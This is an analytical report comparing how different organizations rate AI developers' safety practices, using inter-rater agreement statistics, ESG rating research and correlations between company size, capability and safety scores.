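Averaging the correlations for each pair is one way to summarize three or more raters. Kendall's W does almost the same thing in one step. It runs from 0, when the raters' orderings cancel out completely, to 1, when they are identical. The first step is to add up each company's ranks. Among the five developers in all three ratings, Anthropic's total is 3 (first place three times), OpenAI's is 7, Google DeepMind's is 9, Meta's is 11 and xAI's is 15. The average total is 9. If S is the sum of the squared distances from that average, m the number of raters and n the number of companies, then:

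S = 36 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 36 = 80

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ - n)) = (12 × 80) / (9 × 120) = 0.89

Three random orderings would agree this closely only about 0.4% of the time. But Anthropic and xAI contribute 72 of the 80 points in the sum of squared deviations from which Kendall's W is calculated. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta alone, W is 0.44, and random orderings would agree at least as closely 36% of the time. The raters agree on which of the five companies scores best and which scores worst, but they provide little consistent information about the three in the middle, where a reader is most likely to need help.

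Krippendorff's alpha compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha can be used with any number of raters and with either yes-or-no or numerical ratings, even when some raters have skipped items.

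The Transparency Index publishes enough information to estimate alpha. Its two scorers disagreed on 10.6% of their judgments. The average draft score was about 31 points out of 100, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would disagree 42.8% of the time, so alpha is about 1 - 0.106 / 0.428, or 0.75. Wan and colleagues report that raw agreement was higher than in the first two editions, when it was about 85%. These figures measure agreement within one team applying the same definitions to the same documents, and do not predict whether another organization would reach similar conclusions. SaferAI has no comparable figure because its second pair of researchers reviewed existing scores instead of scoring the frameworks from scratch.

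A third measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the companies rather than from differences between raters or random error. Some versions fall when one rater is consistently stricter than the others, which an ordinary correlation ignores. The measure requires all raters to use the same scale, so it would suit the grades within a panel better than a comparison of SaferAI with the Transparency Index.

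### Meta and Google DeepMind

The best-known disagreement between raters is over how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, as Stelling and colleagues point out in their own paper. The AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind well ahead, giving it a C and Meta a D+.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater assesses. SaferAI reads only the frameworks, while the other raters also give credit for safety research and for the documents that companies publish with their models. Meta's framework scored 41% for risk modeling, the highest of the twelve companies, because it describes concrete scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe and the steps that would lead there. It also has more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's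 framework relies more on optional wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

This explanation fits AI Lab Watch well, since it gave the two companies very different scores, but it fits the AI Safety Index less well. The index's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's own indicators, and its panel still graded Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-). Changes in the frameworks may explain some of the disagreement, since both companies had published new versions by the time the panel graded them. The reviewers may also have judged the same passages differently or weighted the indicators differently. The gap between the companies is small in both ratings, so the safest conclusion is that their frameworks are about equally good by SaferAI's criteria.

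### Why ESG raters disagree

Researchers have studied the same problem on a much larger scale among ESG ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading agencies on 924 companies that all six had rated. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55. Krippendorff preferred values above 0.8 and considered 0.667 the minimum for tentative conclusions. Some companies in the top tenth at one agency were below average at others.

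Credit ratings from different agencies, by comparison, correlate at about 0.99. Berg and colleagues attribute the difference partly to definitions. A credit rating estimates the chance that a borrower will default, while ESG performance depends on values that differ between people and change over time. They also point to financial reporting standards, which have had a century to converge. AI safety ratings resemble ESG ratings in both respects, because raters have no agreed outcome to predict and companies have no standard reporting format.

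Correlations between AI raters cannot be reliably compared with those between ESG raters. The AI correlations look higher, but they come from five to eight companies with grades from C+ to F, and a wide range of quality makes agreement easier. For the three companies in the middle, the average rank correlation between AI raters is only 0.17.

Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts. Scope divergence arises when one agency considers something another leaves out, such as lobbying. Measurement divergence arises when two agencies assess the same thing in different ways. For example, one might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of labor lawsuits against it. Weight divergence arises when agencies disagree about how much each topic should count.

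To separate the three, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, corruption and product safety. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category to give every company a category score. They then used regression, a statistical method for finding the weights that best reproduce a known result, to estimate how each agency combined category scores into a final rating. The estimated weights explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the agencies' actual ratings.

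With scores and weights in hand, they could take apart the gap between any two agencies' ratings of a company. Categories that only one of the agencies covered made up the scope part. For the categories that both covered, the researchers applied one common set of weights to both agencies' scores, so any gap that remained had to come from measurement. What was left over was the weight part. Across all companies, the share of each part is:

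share = covariance(part, total gap) / variance(total gap)

Variance measures how much the total gap varies from company to company, and covariance measures how much one part of the gap varies with the total. The three shares add up to 100%.

On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%, but these shares varied widely between pairs of ratings. For one pair from the same provider, scope accounted for 81%, presumably because both ratings drew on similar data but covered different topics. An alternative calculation method made scope as important as measurement, although weights still mattered little. The finding that weights matter least therefore seems more reliable than the split between measurement and scope.

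Agencies even disagreed about matters of public record. Their scores for whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people had a correlation of 0.59. On lobbying, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other. Disagreements partly cancel out when agencies combine many categories, so a total score can look more reliable than its components.

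Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect". An agency that gives a company a good score in one category tends to give it good scores in others too, beyond what the company's scores from other agencies would suggest. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that agencies assign analysts to companies instead of topics, so an analyst's general impression of a company affects every judgment. Another is that some agencies withhold good marks whenever a company leaves a question unanswered, whatever it does in practice.

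### Scope, measurement and weight in AI ratings

Nobody could repeat this analysis for AI developers with much confidence, because estimating dozens of weights requires data on hundreds of companies. The three categories still help sort individual disagreements. For example, DeepSeek's positions in the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index are very different, mostly because the indexes differ in scope. The Transparency Index covers data, computing power and model design, which the AI Safety Index largely leaves out.

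The two indexes measure whistleblowing differently. The Transparency Index checks only whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy, while the AI Safety Index has three indicators, covering how open the policy is, how good it is, and whether employees can safely use it. A company that publishes a sound policy and then punishes critics could therefore do well on the Transparency Index and badly on the AI Safety Index.

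SaferAI's scores allow a direct test of weights. They put Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI when all four dimensions count equally. Without risk governance, the averages are:

Anthropic: (26 + 21 + 41) / 3 = 29.3

OpenAI: (32 + 28 + 38) / 3 = 32.7

Without governance, OpenAI would be ahead by more than three points. It would also come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally. Removing governance would drop G42 from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind, which would tie at 23.3%.

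Weights could therefore matter more among AI developers than they do among ESG-rated companies, at least for questions about who is first.

Outsiders cannot separate disagreements about weights from disagreements about measurement in the AI Safety Index, because each reviewer weighs the indicators privately. If two reviewers gave a company a B and a D for governance, they might disagree about the quality of its whistleblowing policy, or only about how much the policy should count.

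A reviewer who grades a company in several domains may also carry an impression from one domain to the next. Anthropic has the highest grade in five of the index's six domains, which could reflect consistently better practices, a favorable general impression, or both. SaferAI has some protection against this carryover because it split the initial scoring between two researchers.

### More disclosure can mean more disagreement

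*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) reports that greater disclosure by companies leads to greater disagreement between the agencies that give them ESG ratings. Companies that disclose more may also differ in other ways from those that disclose less, so the study also examined changes within the same company over time. Another test used new rules that forced some companies to disclose more, and compared how disagreement changed for those companies and for others. The result held in both cases.

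A likely reason is that more information gives raters more to interpret. If a company publishes nothing about how it treats workers, most agencies will give it a similar low or default score. Once it publishes a long report, one agency may be impressed by its training programs and another troubled by its accident rate.

The AI ratings may show the same pattern. All three raters rank xAI, which has published comparatively little about safety, last among the five companies they all cover. They disagree about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have published much more. Anthropic is an exception, since it also publishes a great deal but every rater ranks it first. Five companies are too few to establish whether the pattern holds, but the ESG result is a reason to doubt that new disclosure laws in California and the EU will be enough to bring the raters closer to agreement.

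Berg and colleagues nevertheless recommend that regulators harmonize what companies disclose. The two positions are compatible, because disclosing more is different from disclosing in a common format. If every AI developer had to report results from the same tests in the same way, raters would have less room to interpret them differently.

### Shared evidence and confidential grades

Agreement between raters is most informative when they work independently. If two raters rely on the same research, an error in it will affect both, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. The AI Safety Index overlaps with SaferAI in this way, because its Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence. Its Existential Safety domain also uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, with additions of its own. The index does not directly use the other raters' scores.

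The SaferAI material seems to have little direct effect. Removing the Safety Frameworks domain would leave the five shared companies in the same order and the correlation with SaferAI at 0.90.

A wider problem is that all the raters read many of the same public documents. They would all put Alder ahead of Birch, the hypothetical company with identical practices and less paperwork. Their rank correlation would be 1 even though they would all be wrong. High agreement can show that raters read the public record in similar ways, but not that the record is accurate or complete.

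Agreement within the AI Safety Index panel is even harder to assess, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Reviewers may speak more freely if companies cannot identify who gave them a low grade, but the institute could publish Krippendorff's alpha for each domain without revealing any individual's grades. Alpha can be calculated even though not every reviewer grades every domain. Readers could then judge whether a difference such as that between OpenAI's 2.28 and Google DeepMind's 2.01 is large compared with the usual differences between reviewers.

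### When disagreement is useful

Some disagreement between raters is useful. Stelling and colleagues argue that their results complement the other assessments because each measures a different part of safety practice. A government official checking whether frameworks contain enforceable commitments needs SaferAI's scores, while someone who wants to know how a company obtained its training data needs the Transparency Index. Combining the ratings into one ranking would hide the differences these readers care about.

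Berg and colleagues similarly argue that ESG raters can legitimately choose different topics and weights, because people who use ratings have different priorities. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) go further and oppose standardizing ESG ratings. They argue that a single standard would lock in an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. These arguments apply at least as strongly to AI safety, where methods are newer and nobody has shown which indicators predict harm.

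The argument does not justify every kind of disagreement. If two raters examine the same practice and reach opposite conclusions, at least one has probably made a mistake or used a poor indicator. Berg and colleagues consider measurement divergence a problem for this reason, and it was the largest part of the disagreement they found. Conflicting ratings can also leave companies unsure what to improve, which can weaken their incentive to improve anything.

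The disagreement over DeepSeek is helpful because it shows that a company can describe its models fairly openly while publishing almost nothing about how it would prevent a disaster. It is less helpful that the panel and SaferAI rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders on SaferAI's indicators. Resolving that disagreement would require comparing the panel's reasons with SaferAI's, criterion by criterion and on the same versions of the two frameworks.

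## Do larger, richer or more capable developers score higher?

No published study appears to have correlated AI developers' safety ratings with their size. In a rough calculation from public figures, company value correlates weakly with SaferAI's scores (0.23), hardly at all with the Transparency Index (0.07) and strongly with the latest AI Safety Index (0.76). All three correlations change a great deal depending on which companies are included and how size is defined.

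### The closest published comparisons

Wan and colleagues compared established technology firms with start-ups on the Transparency Index and reported averages of 46.4 and 35.6. Their list of six established firms includes xAI, but 46.4 is the average of the other five. With xAI included, the final scores average 41.0 for the established firms and 40.4 for the start-ups, and both groups have a median of 35. Excluding IBM instead changes the established firms' average even more, lowering it to 30.2 for the other five, about ten points below the start-ups.

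*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI came first with 83%. Apple, one of the world's most valuable companies, came last with 13%, and Nvidia also finished outside the top six. Scores seem to have depended more on building frontier models than on market value. The comparison is a little unfair to Apple, which signed only five months before the evidence cut-off, and some of the promises, such as protecting model weights, fit frontier developers best.

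Size is more clearly associated with disclosure among large companies in general. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated*, searched the public documents of 200 listed companies for acknowledgments of 24 AI risks. They found that 68% of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged at least one risk and estimated that 38% of the largest 1,000 did, which implies about 35% of those ranked 101 to 1,000. Technology companies are more common in the top 100 and acknowledge more risks, but industry does not explain the whole difference. In six of seven industry groups, the companies in the top 100 acknowledged more risks on average than the group as a whole. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares. A company can also acknowledge a risk without acting on it.

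### Measuring the developers

Good data on company size are scarce. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* points out that frontier developers have mostly been private companies, parts of larger companies, or companies in countries with weak reporting requirements. The table shows the larger companies in the December 2025 ratings. It groups the publicly traded ones into size bands because a rank correlation uses only their order.

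| Company | Value, around December 2025 | Yearly revenue, 2025 | Arena rating, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | over $4 trillion | over $150 billion | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | over $3 trillion | over $350 billion | 1,494 |
| Microsoft | over $3 trillion, below Alphabet | over $250 billion | – |
| Amazon | over $2 trillion | over $600 billion | – |
| Meta | over $1 trillion | over $150 billion | – |
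| OpenAI | $500 billion | $13 billion | 1,481 |
| Alibaba | over $300 billion | over $100 billion | 1,449 |
| IBM | over $250 billion | over $60 billion | – |
| xAI | $230 billion | $3.2 billion, including X | 1,495 |
| Anthropic | $183 billion | $5 billion | 1,503 |
| DeepSeek | no published figure | no published figure | 1,424 |

The valuations of the three American start-ups come from *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026), a report for investors by the data company PitchBook. OpenAI's is from a share sale in October 2025, Anthropic's is from a funding round in September 2025, and xAI's is from a funding round in January 2026. The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are annualized rates from the summer of 2025, published in the *New AI Companies Data Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. xAI's revenue figure is also from Rolfes, who puts the company's revenue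 without the social network X at only about $500 million. The Arena ratings are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

The smaller companies in the ratings, such as Cohere, Magic, Writer and AI21 Labs, are worth far less than Anthropic. Several have no reliable valuation, so the calculations below treat them as tied for smallest.

### SaferAI's scores

Eight of the twelve companies that SaferAI rates are worth more than $100 billion. Among these eight, the more valuable ones tend to score lower.

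| Company | Rank by value | Rank by SaferAI score | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| xAI | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 1 | 49 |

The squared differences add up to 130:

1 - (6 × 130) / (8 × 63) = -0.55

Nvidia and Anthropic account for 98 of the 130. The correlation is negative for every possible order of the five listed companies, ranging from -0.07 to -0.64, so its sign does not depend on their exact values.

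Adding the four smaller companies (G42, Naver, Cohere and Magic) makes the correlation positive, at 0.23. It stays between 0.13 and 0.32 however the four are ordered. Magic, Naver and Cohere have the three lowest scores, which outweighs the negative pattern among the large companies. G42, the other small company, ranks third, and SaferAI helped write its framework. Without G42, the correlation would be 0.39.

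### The Transparency Index

On the Transparency Index, a company's value has almost no correlation with its score (0.07 across all 13 companies). IBM, a large company, came first with 95 points, but two small companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, came second and third. Without these three, the correlation would be 0.50.

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Microsoft declined to take part) scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these prominent companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. The members disclose much less than other companies about how they build their models and slightly more about how people use them. Wan and colleagues think smaller companies are more willing to describe their data and computing power, while Forum members use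 their greater resources to write usage and privacy policies. If so, size would raise some parts of the score and lower others, with little effect on the total.

Scores seem to depend more on a company's customers than on its size. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses average 68 points, the two that sell mainly to consumers average 22.5, and the seven that do both average 30. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and testing. IBM advertises its models on this basis. But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

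### The AI Safety Index

The top three developers in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also make leading models and are extremely valuable. A software vendor's overview, *Top AI Companies to Watch in 2026* (2026), gives mid-2026 values of $965 billion for Anthropic, $852 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Mistral. SpaceX bought xAI in February for $250 billion. If Alphabet and Meta were still worth more than Anthropic, Alibaba and xAI were worth about the same, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral were worth the least, the correlation between value and score is 0.76. If Meta was instead worth less than both Anthropic and OpenAI, the correlation would be 0.84.

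The same calculation for the December 2025 edition gives only 0.17. Part of the increase came from changes in the grades, as Meta moved up from sixth to fourth and Mistral entered in last place. Combining the July grades with the December company values gives 0.56. The rest of the increase, from 0.56 to 0.76, came from changes in company values. Anthropic's value rose fivefold between the two editions, while its score went from 2.67 to 2.66.

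### How uncertain the correlations are

A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for a rank correlation r among n companies. It converts r to z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 - r)), adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1.06 / (n - 3)), and converts the two results back to correlations. The interval shows roughly which underlying correlations are compatible with the data.

| Rating | Companies | Correlation with value | 95% interval |
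|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, all | 12 | 0.23 | -0.41 to 0.72 |
| SaferAI, eight most valuable | 8 | -0.55 | -0.91 to 0.28 |
| Transparency Index, all | 13 | 0.07 | -0.52 to 0.61 |
| Transparency Index, without the top three | 10 | 0.50 | -0.20 to 0.87 |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 | 0.17 | -0.62 to 0.79 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 9 | 0.76 | 0.17 to 0.95 |

Only the July 2026 interval excludes zero. Chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 2% of the time, but the table has six correlations, which makes at least one such result more likely. The intervals are also calculated as if the companies were a random sample, which they are not. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would take about 90 companies, many more than any rater covers.

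### Parents, revenue and computing power

These calculations use the parent company's value, so Nvidia counts as the largest AI developer in SaferAI's ratings, although it earns most of its money from chips. Rolfes left Google, Meta and Amazon out of a ranking of AI companies because investors cannot value their AI operations separately. He suggested that Google's AI operations might make up 5% to 10% of the company.

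If the AI operations of Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are each worth less than Anthropic but more than the four small companies, then OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic become the three largest developers. Among the top eight, the correlation between company value and SaferAI's scores changes from -0.55 to 0.35, which reverses the main finding about the large companies. For all twelve companies, it rises from 0.23 to 0.58. Nobody knows whether this assumption is right, but it is at least as reasonable as crediting Google DeepMind with the value of Google's advertising business.

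The result for the AI Safety Index also depends on which valuation is used for xAI. Rolfes reports that SpaceX and xAI were together worth $1.25 trillion when they merged. Using that figure for xAI instead of $250 billion lowers the July correlation from 0.76 to 0.56, and the interval then includes zero.

Ranking companies by revenue instead of value changes the results somewhat. Amazon has the highest revenue of SaferAI's large companies, while Nvidia drops to fourth or fifth. The correlation among the eight is between -0.14 and -0.26, depending on whether Meta or Nvidia has the higher revenue. For the Transparency Index it is 0.13, and for the July AI Safety Index it is 0.61. Revenue estimates for private companies vary. For early 2026, Rolfes gives annualized revenue of $20 billion for OpenAI and $14 billion for Anthropic, while Voronoi (2026), a data visualization site that draws on Epoch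 AI's figures, gives $24 billion and $19 billion.

Some of the Transparency Index's best performers look small when measured by computing power. IBM told the index team that its model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer said its model cost $7 million to $8 million. No other company in the index disclosed a cost. Wan and colleagues also note that the developers whose models probably used the most computing power, by Epoch AI's estimates, are the most secretive about it. IBM is a large company that scored well with a cheap model, so whether its score suggests that size helps or hurts depends on whether it is counted as a large or small developer.

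### Capability

Six companies have both an Arena rating in the table above and a grade in the July AI Safety Index. The rank correlation between the two is 0.60, and a random ordering of six companies would produce a correlation at least that strong about 24% of the time. xAI is the main exception, with the second-highest Arena rating and an F for safety. Without xAI, the correlation would be 0.90. For the same six companies, the correlation between Arena ratings and Transparency Index scores is 0.37, although the Arena ratings are three months newer than the Transparency Index scores.

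Small differences in capability make these rankings fragile. Arena ratings translate into the chance that a user prefers one model's answer to another's:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(-difference / 400))

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 22 points, so users would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. Anthropic leads DeepSeek by 79 points, but even then users would prefer its model only 61% of the time. The differences in safety grades are much larger.

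The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has a similar problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. That seven-point range is almost as wide as the average eight-point gap Epoch AI found in 2026 between the best models with downloadable weights and the best closed ones.

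More capable developers may even be less transparent. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months of progress, but their developers average 50 on the Transparency Index, compared with 35 for developers of closed models. Capability clearly doesn't determine safety by itself. xAI is an example among companies, and *Safety, or Just Capability* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found that models of similar capability differ in safety from one developer to another.

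### The companies that raters leave out

The Future of Life Institute picks companies largely by capability, which limits what its index can show about capability. When a sample covers only part of the normal range, correlations usually shrink. If the correlation in the full population is R, and the spread there is u times as wide as in the sample, the expected correlation in the sample is:

(R / u) / √(1 - R² + R² / u²)

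If R = 0.60 and the spread is twice as wide as the sample's, the formula gives 0.35. It assumes a straight-line relationship, so it is only a rough guide here. It applies less to market value, which ranges from $20 billion for Mistral to trillions of dollars for Alphabet.

The institute also makes exceptions to its capability rule for DeepSeek and Mistral, and these have the opposite effect. The two companies came eighth and ninth. Without them, the July correlation between value and score would be 0.59, and the interval would include zero.

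SaferAI's omission of some companies may hide a strong correlation between company value and score. Stelling and colleagues name six organizations that promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit and did not publish one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research center in Abu Dhabi. All six are smaller than the eight largest companies SaferAI rated. Giving each a score of zero would raise the correlation from 0.23 to 0.64. IBM and Samsung also signed in Seoul, but neither is listed among the companies with a framework or the six without. Adding these two with scores of zero as well would lower the correlation to 0.52.

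A score of zero is fair for a missing public commitment, though harsh for a company that may have unpublished rules. The exercise suggests that a company's size is more closely related to whether it publishes a framework than to how good the framework is.

Missing companies matter less for the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues name nine companies that did not take part, ranging from Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft to Cohere and Stability AI. Giving all nine the lowest score would leave the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.06.

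### Country, law and founding mission

Differences between countries could explain much of the AI Safety Index result. American companies own the top four developers, while Chinese and French developers, most of them much smaller, fill four of the bottom five places. The July correlation between company value and score is 0.76 for the full list but 0.20 among the five American-owned developers. The 0.20 figure is unreliable, since it would rise to 0.70 if Meta were worth less than Anthropic and OpenAI. Among SaferAI's eight most valuable companies, all of them American, the correlation is negative. Large American developers may score well in the full lists because they are American, because they are large, or because they publish in the language and format raters expect.

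Laws can also create a correlation directly. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but not smaller ones. As companies comply, size should correlate more strongly with having published safety policies, regardless of what companies would have done voluntarily.

Anthropic and OpenAI have SaferAI's two highest scores. Both were founded with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe or beneficial. They are younger than the technology giants and, though extremely valuable, were still worth less in December 2025. Among the eight most valuable companies SaferAI rates, leaving these two out changes the correlation between value and score from -0.55 to -0.20, so they account for much of the apparent disadvantage of size.

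A statistical model could adjust for country, legal duties and founding mission together, but with only nine companies, each adjustment makes a correlation harder to detect. The correlation needed for statistical significance rises from about 0.7 with no adjustments to about 0.82 with all three. The factors also overlap so much that the model would have few useful comparisons. It would need, for example, a small American developer without a safety mission and a huge Chinese developer with one.

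### Why a correlation is not a bias

A large company might score well because it does more for safety, because raters give it too much credit, or both. A simple model separates the two:

score = a + b × practice + c × size + error

Here "practice" is the real quality of a company's safety work, and c is the size bias. If practice itself improves by k for each unit of size, comparing scores with size alone will show a slope of:

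c + b × k

Suppose b is 1 and size bias adds 5 points for every tenfold increase in company value. If larger companies also have better practices, worth another 5 points per tenfold increase, scores will rise by 10 points. If their practices are worse by 5 points, scores will not rise at all, even though the size bias is the same. So neither the near-zero correlation on the Transparency Index nor the 0.76 correlation on the AI Safety Index proves whether that index has a size bias.

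Larger developers probably do more in some areas, because human uplift trials need many participants and protecting a model from theft takes specialized staff and equipment. SaferAI's scores weakly support this. Across the twelve companies, company value has a correlation of 0.35 with risk treatment, which covers safeguards and security, and 0.12 with risk governance, where a small company can more easily commit to good rules. With so few companies, the difference could easily be chance. SaferAI also scores what companies promise in writing, so a large company's higher security score could reflect better protection or only a fuller description of it.

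## What did ESG ratings show about company size?

Most studies find that larger companies get higher ESG scores, and the pattern persisted after a revision that the most-studied ratings provider said had minimized it. Researchers can measure this pattern far more precisely in ESG ratings than in ratings of AI developers, because they have ESG scores for thousands of companies over two decades. They have been less able to determine how much of the advantage large companies deserve.

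Most of this research uses one database, which has had several names. It began as ASSET4, belonged to Thomson Reuters and then Refinitiv, and is now part of the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). Since ESG agencies often disagree about the same company, results from this database may not hold for other agencies' ratings.

### From disclosure to score

LSEG (2026) collects more than 860 measures per company from annual reports, sustainability reports, websites and press releases, and uses 186 of them for its score. Many are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a water efficiency policy, and others are quantities, such as its energy use. LSEG does not accept private information or estimate missing data.

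The measures fall into ten categories, including emissions, human rights and management. LSEG ranks each company within each category, against its industry for environmental and social matters and against its country for governance:

category score = (companies with a worse value + ½ × companies with the same value, including itself) / companies with a value

The overall score is a weighted average of the ten category scores, and the weights depend on the industry. In LSEG's example for water utilities, emissions count for 15% and human rights for 5%. LSEG converts the overall score into one of twelve letter grades, from D- to A+.

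LSEG bases some of these weights on how many companies in an industry report on each topic. It counts only large and mid-sized companies, because small ones report less. The reporting habits of larger companies therefore help determine the weights applied to companies of all sizes.

### How silence lowers a score

When LSEG finds no relevant disclosure on a yes-or-no item, it usually gives the company a zero, the same score it would give if the company had said it lacked the policy. LSEG's worked example of 22 water utilities shows the effect on a whole category. Nine utilities score exactly 0 for environmental innovation, and eight share the next-lowest score, 0.31. The formula gives (0 + 8/2) / 13 = 0.31 only if the nine companies at zero are left out of the count. A company with nothing on record therefore gets no points, whereas an ordinary ranking would have given it a low place.

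Suppose ten paint makers in one country have identical environmental and social policies, but the six large ones publish everything and the four small ones publish nothing. The six large companies tie in every environmental and social category, so each scores (0 + 6/2) / 6 = 0.50, while the small ones score 0. If all ten also score 0.50 on governance, and the weights for water utilities are used, the large companies get about 50 points out of 100 and the small ones about 13. On LSEG's scale, the large companies would be graded C+ and the small ones D, even though their policies are the same.

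Refinitiv said in a press release about its revised method that it had previously given an unreported item 0.5, as a kind of benefit of the doubt, and now gave it zero to encourage disclosure. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings* (2024) dates the change to 2020 and finds that the companies it hurt most improved their scores more in later years.

The table compares the two rules for four imaginary companies and ten good practices. Each score is a share of the ten possible points, before any ranking.

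| Company | Practices it has | Items it reports on | Score with 0.5 for missing items | Score with 0 for missing items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, good conduct | 8 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Small, good conduct | 8 | 5 (4 yes, 1 no) | 65 | 40 |
| Large, poor conduct | 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Small, poor conduct | 2 | 5 (1 yes, 4 no) | 35 | 10 |

When a company didn't disclose its conduct, the old rule moved its score toward the middle, which lowered the score if the conduct was good and raised it if the conduct was bad. The new rule lowers the score in both cases. For companies with good conduct, not disclosing it now lowers the score by 40 points instead of 15.

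Either rule can be roughly right, because the most accurate mark for a missing item, on average, is the share of companies that have the practice among those that don't disclose it. If that share is one in twenty, zero is nearly right, but if it is half, the right mark is 0.5 and zero is far too low. A rater that sees only public documents can't measure the share, which probably varies by item and by company size, since a small company may have a sound policy and nobody to write it up.

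### Measuring the size effect

Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel published the best-known test in 2020, using the ASSET4 scores from Thomson Reuters. They found that a company's score had a significant positive correlation with its size, its resources for providing ESG data and how much of its data was available. Typical signs of reporting resources in this research are a corporate social responsibility (CSR) committee and a report that follows the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used standard.

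Their method was a linear mixed model, a type of regression that suits repeated observations of the same companies. In simplified form:

score = baseline + β × size + controls + company effect + year effect + error

The company effect accounts for each company's usual score, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect every company. The number of interest, β, is the change in score that goes with one extra unit of size. Researchers usually measure size on a logarithmic scale, where a company one unit higher is about 2.7 times as large and a company 2.3 units higher is ten times as large.

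Refinitiv claimed in the same press release that its revised scores had "minimal company size and transparency biases". Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel (2023) applied the earlier model to the revised database in *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* and found that the bias remained. The asset manager Mirova gives the article's main figures in its summary, *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*.

| Score | Points per unit of size, earlier study | Points per unit of size, 2023 study |
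|---|---|---|
| Overall ESG | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Environmental | 4 | 6.7 |
| Social | not analyzed | 6.3 |
| Governance | not analyzed | 3.7 |

If these units are on the usual logarithmic scale, a company ten times the size of another would have scored about 8 points higher in the earlier study and about 13 points higher in the later one.

The switch from 0.5 to zero for missing items would produce an increase like this, but the comparison does not prove that it did, because the two studies cover different companies and years. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) also downloaded the provider's historical ratings in 2018 and again in 2020, and found that the provider had made widespread changes to scores for the same past years. A researcher who repeats an old analysis on current data is therefore partly testing different scores.

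A later replication by He, Lohre and van Zanten (2025), in *Sustainability Matters*, found a smaller effect using 20,693 yearly observations from 2010 to 2022 and four measures of size. A one-unit increase in size was associated with a rating 2.4 points higher when size was measured by market value, 2.6 by staff, 3.6 by revenue and 3.8 by total assets. These figures control for profitability, debt, environmental certificates and reporting resources, so they exclude any part of the size advantage that comes from those factors.

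The sample probably lowered the estimates too. About 99% of the observations came from companies that followed the Global Reporting Initiative, and 89% came from companies with a CSR committee. The sample therefore included very few of the small companies that report almost nothing and that the zero rule hurts most. Even in this group, having a CSR committee was associated with 6.1 extra points, about as much as having ten times as many employees.

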